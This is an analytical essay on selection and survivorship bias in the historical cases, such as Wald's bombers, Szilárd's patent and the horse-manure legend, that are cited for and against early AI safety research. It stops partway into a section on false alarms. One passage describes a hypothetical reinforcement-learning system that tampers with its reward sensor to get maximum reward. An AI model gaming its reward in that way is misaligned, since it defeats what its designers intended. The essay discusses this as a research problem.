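# Survivorship and selection bias in the historical precedents cited for early AI safety work

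## How a remembered sample misleads about early work

Some AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI from causing serious harm, intended or not, began long before anyone knew what advanced AI systems would look like, and people still disagree about whether starting so early made sense. Supporters of early work cite the nineteenth-century scientists who worked out that carbon dioxide warms the planet, or the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction from Nazi Germany. Sceptics cite the fear that horse manure would bury the great cities, a problem that cars removed. Most of these cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they are a poor guide to how often early work is useful.

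A funder deciding whether to pay for safety research on a technology that does not exist yet would like to know how often such research has proved useful, but usually has only famous cases to go by. Holden Karnofsky was in this position in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he conceded that work on so distant a technology "could easily be futile". He made it a priority anyway, and one of his reasons was that the history of philanthropy offers "ample precedent" for slow, patient support of young fields. That may well be right, but such precedents show only that patient support has sometimes succeeded, not how often it has failed.

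In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the safety of future AI, asked whether people can act now in ways that will predictably help decades later. It commissioned a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to look at past attempts. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick, 2013) started with eleven cases that he and MIRI's director had brainstormed. A brainstorm produces only the cases its participants remember, and a commenter soon objected that many of these were known for their prescience or impact.

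### What early AI safety work was

Early AI safety work runs from roughly 2000 to 2016, before large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, came to dominate AI. The field was small. Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, at about $1 million each. Much of the work was mathematics about hypothetical agents, such as how programs that can prove things about each other's code might cooperate.

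By 2016 the work was more varied. Karnofsky's list of open problems included value learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, and tools for making machine learning systems easier to understand. It also included a problem with reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough system could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, which would satisfy the formal objective but is almost certainly not what the designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year, set out an agenda closer to the machine learning of the day. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective on the field, treats the paper as an early step in a partial shift towards empirical work that began around the time of OpenAI's founding.

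The obvious threat to this early work was a paradigm change, meaning a change in how engineers build a technology that can make earlier safety work irrelevant. Someone who proved theorems about an agent with an explicit goal was betting that later systems would have something like one. Engineers then got their results by training large neural networks, and nobody writes down the goals of such a network, if it has any. Other early work probably fared better. For example, the worry about systems gaming their reward carried over because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models.

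People in the field recognized the risk at the time. Karnofsky had once put significant weight on the argument that important approaches to AI would change so much that earlier technical work would very likely be irrelevant. He later gave it less weight, partly because he had come to see at least a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years, which would leave less time for approaches to change. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

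The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic about specific research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he argued that people are "nearsighted" about time because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to address it. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. It could address the wrong risk, address the right one in the wrong way, or duplicate what others would do anyway with better tools. He made an exception for early research that helps choose a direction or attract people and money, since those benefits compound.

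Ord's tenth and Karnofsky's revised view are both considered judgements, and neither man had a count of past efforts to check them against.

### Cases, classes and rates

*Anticipatory work* is research or preparation that people do before the technology or danger it concerns has taken its final form. A *precedent* is a past case that someone cites as evidence of what early AI safety work can or cannot achieve. The *reference class* is the group of past cases that someone compares a new case to, and the *base rate* is the share of that class that had a given outcome. If the class is all anticipatory work on dangerous technologies since 1900, and 5 in every 100 efforts proved useful, the base rate of usefulness is 5%. A narrower class, such as work that began at least twenty years ahead, could have a quite different rate.

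*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then drawing conclusions about how such cases turn out. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. The two often occur together, but someone who avoids the first by including every success and failure in the library can still commit the second, because the library doesn't include the efforts that nobody wrote up.

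### Wald's bombers

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked on aircraft damage for the American military. He wanted to know how dangerous a hit was, but he had damage records only for planes that came back. He wrote his memoranda on the problem around 1943, and the Center for Naval Analyses later reprinted them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

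In one of Wald's hypothetical examples, 400 bombers set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 are undamaged and the other 119 have 202 hits between them. The fuselage has 78 of the hits and the engines only 39, so the fuselage at first seems to need the protection.

Wald begins with the danger of a hit anywhere. Suppose a plane survives each hit with the same probability $q$, however many it has already taken. Write $a_j$ for the share of all 400 planes that came back with $j$ hits. For that many to have come back, a larger share, $a_j/q^j$, must have taken $j$ hits in the first place. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every missing plane, so these shares must add up to the share of planes that took any hits at all:

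$$\frac{0.170}{q} + \frac{0.072}{q^2} + \frac{0.030}{q^3} + \frac{0.025}{q^4} = 0.400$$

The solution is $q = 0.85$, so a hit downs a plane 15% of the time on average. To find the chance of surviving a hit to a given part, Wald compares the part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the plane's surface, which he takes as the chance that a given hit lands there. Engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61.

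| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

Engine damage is scarce on the returning planes because planes with engine damage tended not to return.

Wald's calculation depends on information from outside the returning planes. He knew how many planes had set out, and he assumed that he knew where bullets tend to strike. He shows why he needed that assumption with a case in which every hit on the returning planes is in one area. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the returning planes would look the same either way. His remedy was to get the pattern of fire independently, from the known spread of the guns or by shooting dummy bullets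 at a plane.

In the popular version of the story, Wald tells the air force to put armour on the engines. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds no such advice in Wald's memoranda, which are highly technical. The rest of the story has some support. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in Wald's group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. The memoranda narrowly survived. Around 1980 Wallis handed over a box of the group's loose papers. Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses read them all, judged most not worth preserving and saved only those by Wald.

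Someone who studies anticipatory work through its famous cases sees few of the efforts that were forgotten, and nobody recorded how many efforts began. If most of the remembered efforts were useful, that could be because early work is usually useful or because useless early work is usually forgotten.

### The recall formula

A little arithmetic shows how large the distortion can get. Let $p$ be the base rate of usefulness among all anticipatory efforts, remembered or not. Let $r_u$ be the chance that people remember a useful effort and $r_n$ the chance that they remember a useless one. The *recall ratio*, $r_u/r_n$, is how many times likelier people are to remember a useful effort than a useless one. Out of $N$ efforts, people will on average remember $N p\, r_u$ useful ones and $N(1-p)\, r_n$ useless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of usefulness among remembered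 cases, meaning the number of useful cases for each useless one:

$$\text{remembered odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_u}{r_n}$$

In words, the remembered odds equal the true odds times the recall ratio.

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 200 early efforts were useful, a base rate of 5%. If people remember 80% of the useful efforts and 5% of the useless ones, the remembered set contains, on average, 8 useful efforts and 9.5 useless ones, so about 46% of it is useful. The same result comes from multiplying the true odds of 1 to 19 by the recall ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), which gives odds of 16 to 19. A reader who knew only the remembered efforts would conclude that early work pays off nearly half the time, although the true rate is 5%.

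$N$ has dropped out of the formula, so a longer list of famous cases does not fix the problem. With 2,000 efforts and the same rates, the remembered set would hold 80 useful cases and 95 useless ones, so the useful share would still be 46%. The larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more reliable. The overall level of recall cancels out too, so remembering 16% of useful cases and 1% of useless ones gives the same result as remembering 80% and 5%.

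The gap between 5% and 46% matters for a funding decision. At 46%, a useful effort has to return a little over twice the cost of an average effort for the whole portfolio to break even. At 5%, it has to return twenty times that cost. Karnofsky described his own decision as "hits-based giving", a policy of accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. A funder with that policy can tolerate a 5% base rate if the stakes are high enough.

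The model is crude because it sorts efforts into useful and useless and gives every effort in a group the same chance of being remembered. Usefulness comes in degrees, and people probably remember the most useful efforts best. If so, judging by famous successes also leads us to overestimate how much good a typical success does.

### When failures are easier to remember

The recall ratio can also be below 1, because a precaution that works may leave nothing to see, while a confident prediction that fails makes a good story. Suppose that half of 200 efforts were useful, and swap the invented recall rates, so that people remember 5% of the useful efforts and 80% of the useless ones. From the 5 useful and 80 useless cases they remember, early work will appear to succeed about 6% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

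The history of AI forecasting partly fits this pattern. Muehlhauser (2016) traced well-known early predictions back to their sources and found that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of them. In a much-quoted line from 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. The surrounding passage lists jobs in which he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage, including operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied ever saying this. People quote more guarded statements less often. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away.

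Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and he did not conclude that the early optimism was a myth. His cases are forecasts rather than research efforts. They make it plausible that the recall ratio falls below 1 in some fields, but they don't measure how far below.

### Running the formula backwards

Dividing the remembered odds by the recall ratio would correct for the bias, but nobody knows the recall ratio. The same remembered share of 46% would imply different true shares under different assumptions about it.

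| Assumed recall ratio | True share of useful efforts |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 1/4 | 77% |
| 1/16 | 93% |

The same set of famous cases could exist whether early work is nearly always useless or nearly always useful. Knowing the direction of the bias would help somewhat, because anyone who could show that people remember useful efforts at least as well as useless ones could treat 46% as a ceiling. But the direction may depend on who is remembering. Advocates and sceptics of early work have often read different books, so they can reach opposite conclusions by reasoning correctly from the cases they know.

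The direct way to estimate the recall ratio is to take a list of efforts compiled without regard to outcome and check which ones people still remember. This requires finding out what happened to the forgotten efforts, and anyone who has done that can calculate the base rate directly from the list instead of inferring it from the famous cases. A recall ratio estimated in one well-documented field might still be useful in a field without such a list, provided that people remember and forget efforts in much the same way in both.

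## The case that past successes show early work can pay

Nobody can work out how often early work succeeds from a list of famous successes, but people who defend such work often don't need to know that. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote that he wanted to test the sceptical claim that it is very hard to improve a specific distant event through a highly targeted action today. The action might have no lasting effect, miss its mark or backfire. The strongest version of this claim is that nobody can do anything useful about a danger that is decades away. A single clear success would refute that version, even if people remember the case only because it succeeded. A detailed example can also show how foresight works, which a success rate cannot.

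### The examples and what they are meant to prove

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon included a paragraph with three examples in an early draft of their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They wrote that Szilárd saw the destructive potential of a nuclear chain reaction and filed his patent in a way that kept it secret from the Nazis. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear power plants correctly predicted several details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Muehlhauser and Salamon cut the paragraph because they hadn't had time to check whether these were reasonable readings of the events. In the emails published as *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser sent the paragraph to Jonah Sinick and asked him to look into all three examples.

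Only Arrhenius was clearly working decades ahead. Rasmussen was four years ahead. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) dates Szilárd's idea to five years before the discovery of fission and twelve years before the atomic bombing of Japan.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has used Szilárd's example to answer people who think that dangerous AI is too far off to worry about. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Szilárd thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) concluded that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough can be hours, rather than the centuries that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested. He added that none of this proves that AI will be the end of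 the world.

Szilárd had his idea within hours of Rutherford's remark, but it depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody had yet observed, and it took another five years to find a suitable one. The episode is still a good reason not to treat a leading expert's dismissal as final. How far to discount such dismissals depends on how many of them turned out to be right, and people seldom retell the cases in which the expert was correct.

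Russell has another argument that needs no historical precedent. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he points out that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. I think most sceptics of early AI safety work could accept this and still object that an asteroid is a known object on a known path, while nobody knew in 2005 what advanced AI would look like. To answer them, defenders of early work must show that people can make progress on a danger before they know its form.

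Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tried to show what such progress might look like in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world where nobody understands how rockets move through space. A character, Beth, worries that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon would not get there. She doesn't know the right path, so she wants to study trajectories in general, which she expects to take longer than any other safety problem. Her visitor, Alfonso, doubts that aircraft will climb even as high as weather balloons in the next century.

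Readers side with Beth because they know about Newton. Yudkowsky makes clear in the dialogue what he thinks AI researchers lack, but the dialogue can't be evidence that they lack it, because he chose a field in which theory turned out to be what people needed. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later reply, grants that Newtonian mechanics would be useful to anyone planning a first trip to the Moon, as would astrodynamics, which in the real world took shape from the 1930s. But it adds that a Moon programme also had to solve many other problems at least as hard as the theory. Engineers whose rocket misses the Moon can also study the miss and try again, so they need the theory first only if an early failure would do too much damage for them to learn from it. That may well be true of AI, but facts about rockets can't show that it is.

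In *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), James Miller, an economist at Smith College, lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. For example, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies, and the East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India. Miller wants to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns we already know. He concludes that our one advantage over past victims is that "we can see the pattern in advance".

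Some of his cases bear directly on the value of starting early. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs almost all large-scale traffic between the internet's networks, dates from 1989. Its designers assumed they could trust the participants and built in no security. Misconfigurations and hijacks have since diverted traffic many times, but nobody can switch the protocol off to replace it, so engineers add partial fixes to an insecure design. Adding security at the start would presumably have been much easier.

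Miller chose his cases because they ended badly. He seems to have come to see this as a weakness, since he agreed, in a comment that appears to be about this essay, that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". A list of disasters can show that somebody should have prepared, but showing that early work helps requires cases where a defence worked.

### Rasmussen's 21 volumes

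Sinick's brief check of the Rasmussen study made the case look much weaker. The study predicted one core-damaging accident per 20,000 years of plant operation. Nuclear plants had run for about 500 years in total by the time of Three Mile Island, so at the predicted rate, the chance of at least one such accident by then was only about 2.5%. Sinick allowed that the accident could have been a fluke. He also noted that Rasmussen's team had based the study on reactor designs different from Three Mile Island's, which partly excuses the estimate but makes it harder to credit the team with foreseeing that accident.

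The study also discussed tidal waves as a possible cause of disaster, which looked prescient after the Fukushima accident in 2011. But Sinick pointed out that the study runs to 21 volumes, so someone could have picked out this prediction afterwards. The same doubt applies to the details of Three Mile Island that the draft had praised. If a long report contains 1,000 specific statements about how an accident might unfold, and each has a 1% chance of matching the next accident by luck, a reader who checks it after the accident should expect to find ten matches. To tell whether the report did better than luck, the reader would have to count the misses too.

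This is selection on the outcome within a single case. Someone could choose the Rasmussen study from a list without knowing how it turned out, and still make it look prescient by choosing which pages to quote.

Sinick thought the study's main lasting value was its pioneering use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances that individual parts and safeguards fail. I find this a more convincing precedent than the predictions, because the method remained in use after the study became obsolete. But it is not a precedent for work on a distant danger, since many people were already worried about nuclear plants and Rasmussen had real plants to study.

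### Szilárd's patent

Sinick also dismissed Szilárd as a precedent in 2013. He thought it "pretty obvious" that anything releasing a huge amount of concentrated energy could be used as a weapon, and equally obvious that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis would not want them to have such a weapon. He would have been more impressed if Szilárd had filed a secret patent years before the Nazis took power. Muehlhauser agreed that they didn't need to investigate further.

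MIRI returned to the Szilárd case anyway, releasing a 72-page report in 2015 in which the researcher Katja Grace checked whether the basic story was true. According to *New report*, MIRI's summary of her conclusions, Szilárd was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on it could be thousands of times as powerful as any yet built, and that such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany. By 2020 his reputation had recovered enough that researchers scoring past cases for prescience used him as their standard.

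I think Sinick underrated the prediction. He was right that it is a short step from a chain reaction to a bomb, but the hard part was taking the chain reaction seriously. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought Szilárd's proposal entirely unworkable.

The patent itself is less impressive, and historians disagree about what it was for. Weart describes it as an attempt to control the use of the idea by the only means open to a scientist. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy whom Grace questioned in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), thinks Szilárd wanted to interest the British authorities. A 1907 law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and have them kept secret, which guaranteed that military and technical staff would look at the idea. Szilárd hoped the authorities would fund research,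 but they didn't. In its summary, MIRI leaves his purpose open and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the attention of the military.

The British government did keep Szilárd's patent secret, so the draft's sentence about it was true in a narrow sense, but the patent did not contain the discovery that mattered. Szilárd had not foreseen fission, which was discovered when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Germany in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium. As Wellerstein explained to Grace, the patent claimed that if some nuclear process took in one neutron and gave out more than one, it could sustain a chain reaction that releases a lot of energy. Szilárd didn't know what that process would be, and he planned to fire neutrons at one material after another, starting with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic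 table. The patent also referred to particles that turned out to be unstable and reactions that would release little or no energy.

Wellerstein sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work. He calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" and wonders whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be right. In his view, the patent looks visionary only if the reader filters out its wrong and confused parts, as one might also do with Rasmussen's 21 volumes.

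Even so, Szilárd's conditional claim seems to me the best part of the case for early work. For five years he had been wrong about the mechanism for a nuclear chain reaction, but he had correctly stated the condition that any mechanism would have to meet. So when he heard about fission in January 1939, he knew at once that he had to find out whether each fission releases more than one neutron on average. The example suggests that some early AI safety work could also survive a paradigm change.

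Szilárd's head start in the physics was small, however. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had not spent five years thinking about chain reactions, but it measured the same quantity and published first. Unlike the others, Szilárd had a plan for keeping the results secret.

### The secrecy campaign

Szilárd had proposed the plan to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935. Under it, nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", and his British colleagues ignored him.

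In 1939 Szilárd tried again from New York. The physicist Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot that a cable about secrecy might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. The cable didn't arrive for eight weeks, and in the meantime Joliot's team published the news that fission releases neutrons. By then German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's papers. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support.

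The French refused because Joliot believed in open science and his team feared losing credit and funding for their research. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. A mistaken press report had led them to think the Americans were already publishing the key result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart concludes that Szilárd's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

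The second attempt went better. In early 1940 Szilárd withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. By that summer a committee of physicists was vetting American papers on fission before publication.

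Withholding the carbon figure is the best candidate for *counterfactual impact*, the difference an effort made compared with what would have happened without it. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign the most important thing Szilárd did, partly because the habit of reviewing papers for security grew into the Manhattan Project's secrecy system.

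All of this successful work came after the discovery of fission, and most of it after the war had begun. The war was much of the reason other physicists were persuaded. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, supported the vetting committee in 1940 but said he would have opposed it six months earlier. Szilárd's early start gave him a plan and the determination to keep proposing it, but other physicists took up the plan only once they also saw the danger.

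### The letter, and influence over the bomb

In August 1939 Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb. In the popular version, told in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, this letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein thinks it made little difference. Roosevelt responded by setting up a modest committee to coordinate research, and Wellerstein suspects that some other part of the government would soon have created a similar one. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort during the war. They changed course because British scientists had worked out that the United States could build one. The committee's chairman failed to pass on the British report, so a British envoy had to come and convince the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took over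 the research and pushed it towards production. Grace's report agrees that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a harsher lesson from what happened next: to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Their report, which Langosco (2022) reviewed in *Linkpost*, follows the scientists who tried to influence how governments used and controlled the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project to avoid an arms race. The two leaders agreed the next month to keep it secret and to put Bohr under surveillance. The petition Szilárd organised in 1945 about the bomb's use on Japan probably never reached President Truman.

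Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved. A commenter objected that Bohr and Szilárd failed mainly because the task was so hard, and partly through bad luck. Szilárd had just won support for getting a memorandum to Roosevelt when he learned that the president was dead. These failures show that well-connected scientists can be right early about a technology without gaining control over it, but a few failures can't establish a general rule about influence, just as a few successes can't establish that early work helps.

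### How much one success proves

An existence proof is weak evidence about a rate when many people have tried. If $N$ independent efforts each have a chance $p$ of being useful, the chance that at least one of them is useful is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 1,000 efforts, this comes to 99.3% if $p$ is 0.5%, and to practically 100% if $p$ is 50%. We should expect to find a success either way, so finding one is almost no evidence about which rate is right. With only ten efforts, the chances would be about 5% and 99.9%, and a single success would be strong evidence for the higher rate. Nobody knows how many people have worked on distant dangers, so we can't say how much weight one success deserves.

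Szilárd's case refutes the view that preparation is pointless until a technology has taken shape. He foresaw a danger more than a decade ahead, without knowing the mechanism, and his preparation helped him later. To support the stronger claim that someone can do useful work decades ahead, defenders need Arrhenius or a similar case. Szilárd's case also doesn't refute the claim Muehlhauser set out to test, that such work is very hard. If anything, the detailed history supports that claim, because Szilárd's patent failed, his first secrecy campaign failed, and historians still argue about how much the second one mattered.

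The history may be more useful as a source of strategies. Ord (2022), studying the development of the atomic bomb, advises readers to treat it "not as a map to one's destination" but as the account of a traveller in a nearby land, who can alert them to dangers and strategies they had not considered. A safety researcher could reasonably learn from Szilárd to work out what would have to be true for a danger to be real, and to determine in advance who would need to cooperate if it were. Whether to spend ten years on such preparation is a separate decision that depends on how often similar preparation achieved nothing.

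## The case that past failures and false alarms show early work is wasted

Sceptics cite their own examples of preparation that achieved nothing to support two separate arguments. The first is that early researchers solve the problems of a technology that engineers will later replace. The second is that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong, so the danger probably doesn't exist. Each argument needs its own evidence, because the first can hold even if the danger is real, and an alarm can be false even if the technology never changes.

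### The horse and the car

Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, made the replacement argument in 2018, after an AI safety workshop organised by Open Philanthropy. His main target was research on systems somewhat more powerful than those that existed then, such as how to supervise a system that learns from rewards, or how to stop it causing unwanted side effects. Researchers often justified this work by its relevance to far more powerful systems later. In 2017, for example, one group built a set of tiny simulated worlds as minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in a toy world is unlikely to behave well in the real one. Gauthier thought such reasoning assumed that engineers would keep building AI in much the same way.

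To show how that assumption can fail, he described New York in the 1890s, where more than 100,000 horses moved people and goods. Their manure turned to dust in dry weather, flooded ground-floor homes when it rained and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A planner would have seen two options: restrict horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or find better ways to remove the waste. Gauthier says he would have chosen the second. Electric trolleys and then cars eventually replaced the horses, which eliminated the waste.

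He concluded that a paradigm change can make early work irrelevant even when the problem remains. When cars replaced horses, manure stopped being a problem, but cars still hit people, as runaway horses had. He thought the devices that now save lives, such as airbags and stop lights, look nothing like the old remedies.

Gauthier then listed features of machine learning that seemed fixed in 2018 but might not last. Engineers trained a system before deploying it, the system learned through many small adjustments to its numerical parameters, it worked on distinct tasks or objectives, and its designers specified in advance what its actions would do. He expected most of these features to be obsolete within decades, though he admitted this was only an intuition. He thought research on how to specify rewards matters only if several of them survive, so he wanted researchers to look for questions and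 solutions that do not depend on any given feature lasting.

Several reviewers of the essay replied that safety research might carry over from one paradigm to the next. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical work but was not convinced about more practical work. That makes it harder to use his argument against all early work, since some of the oldest AI safety work was also the most abstract. Two reviewers suggested that safety research might itself bring about the paradigm change. Gauthier accepted that it could, but thought that much of the research in question was really just better machine learning.

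Eight years later, developers still train neural networks through small adjustments to their parameters, and they rely on reinforcement learning more than they did in 2018. The idea of distinct tasks has held up less well, because a single language model now handles many kinds of task. Gauthier's forecast was about decades, so it is too early to judge.

How much early work a paradigm change destroys depends on two quantities. Let $c$ be the chance that the technology changes before the danger arrives, and $s$ the share of the work's value that survives if it does. If the work keeps its full value when nothing changes, the share it can expect to keep is

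$$1 - c(1-s)$$

If the chance of a change is 80% and a tenth of the value would survive it, the expected value is 28% of the original. For more abstract work, of which 70% might survive, the figure is 76%. Paradigm change alone could cut the value of early research below a tenth, the level Toby Ord thought plausible for specific research, only if the chance of a change were above 90%. Gauthier's example makes it plausible that $s$ can be close to zero, but one example can't establish its usual value.

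### Did anyone predict nine feet of manure?

Gauthier based his essay on the real waste problem and left out the best-known part of the story. In 1894, a writer in The Times of London supposedly predicted that nine feet of manure would bury every street in the city within 50 years. Four years later, delegates to the first international urban planning conference, in New York, are said to have given up after three of the ten scheduled days because none could see a solution. The historian Stephen Davies told both stories without citing a source in *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, which promotes free markets. He used them to argue against planning and against the precautionary principle, which he took to mean banning any technology until someone proves it harmless.

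Nobody has found the prediction. According to the newsletter *Horse Manure Fake News*, The Times could not confirm ever printing it. An article the paper printed on 8 June 1894 complained about dust and mud but forecast no crisis. *Crisis of 1894* (2020), on the personal website The Attic of Gallimaufry, reports no mention of a manure panic from before Davies's article. This does not prove that Davies invented the story, since he may have relied on an older source that nobody has traced.

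The conference is harder to settle. The Attic of Gallimaufry accepts that a planning meeting probably took place around 1898, because contemporary accounts mention one, but nobody has produced minutes showing that it broke up over manure. *Horse Manure Fake News* finds no evidence of the abandoned conference and points out that it would have predated the first recorded conferences on urban planning by several years.

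The story spread anyway. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, repeated both claims and added a forecast that manure in New York would reach third-storey windows by 1930. The Hoover Institution has presented the Times prediction as fact and credited the free market with solving the problem in roughly 25 years. The blog post *parables and horseshit* (2007) conceded that the history was doubtful but defended the story as a parable about the hazards of prediction. The story can illustrate those hazards as a parable, but it isn't evidence of how often predictions fail.

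The manure problem was real. According to Morris, the horses of New York and Brooklyn produced three to four million pounds of manure a day in 1880. Farmers had once paid for it, but by the end of the century there was so much that stable owners had to pay to have it removed, and heaps on vacant lots sometimes reached 40 or even 60 feet. In the 1890s George Waring reorganised New York's street cleaning so successfully that cities across the country copied him. Motor trucks did not finish replacing horse-drawn carts until the 1920s, so better street cleaning had decades to be useful. The fact that cars eventually made this work obsolete does not show that it was wasted.

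Morris's history also undermines one of Gauthier's examples. Around 1900 William Phelps Eno drew up traffic rules to reduce accidents involving horse-drawn vehicles, and Morris credits him with the stop sign, the crosswalk and the stop light. If Morris is right, the stop light came from an attempt to make horse traffic safer, and it survived because a rule about who goes first does not depend on what powers the vehicle. Early work on AI might also survive if it addresses something that old and new systems share.

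The car was also more foreseeable than the story suggests. The Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera predicted in 1896 that cars would rid the streets of manure, and according to The Attic of Gallimaufry, such forecasts were common by the turn of the century. People who foresee a replacement can choose work that won't depend on the old technology.

Even if the legend were entirely true, it would be a poor precedent for AI safety work. The manure was already in the streets, so the danger wasn't distant, and the delegates supposedly went home without preparing anything. At most, the legend would show that people extrapolate trends badly.

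### The naval ram

A better example of wasted preparation came up in the discussion of *Can we know what to do about AI?*, the project in which Jonah Sinick looked for precedents on MIRI's behalf. A commenter suggested the ram, a reinforced projection on a warship's bow for punching a hole in an enemy's hull. Every major navy regarded it as a primary battleship weapon for about 30 years in the late nineteenth century. The only ironclad (armoured warship) that sank after an enemy rammed it in war during that time was the Italian *Re d'Italia*, at the Battle of Lissa in 1866. Several ships also accidentally rammed others of their own navy in peacetime.

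The count leaves out wooden ships, which were easier to sink. A Confederate ironclad had rammed and sunk one in 1862, during the American Civil War. But navies were building rams to fight other ironclads, and rams did very badly at that. Better guns soon let fleets fight at distances where ramming was impossible. Much of the ram's reputation rested on Lissa, so the navies themselves seem to have made the mistake of generalising from one memorable success.

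The ram shows that experts can spend decades preparing for the wrong kind of war, but not how often they do, because the commenter was looking for preparations that had failed. The same navies also invested in armour and heavier guns, which later battleships kept. Even the commenter did not conclude that planning was pointless, and quoted Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. The commenter thought MIRI might do well to think about interventions even if none of its ideas proved directly useful.

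### Fears of new technology

A *false alarm* is a warning about a danger that was never real, not one that people averted. If the warnings about advanced AI are a false alarm, preparing for the danger is a waste, no matter how well researchers foresee the technology.

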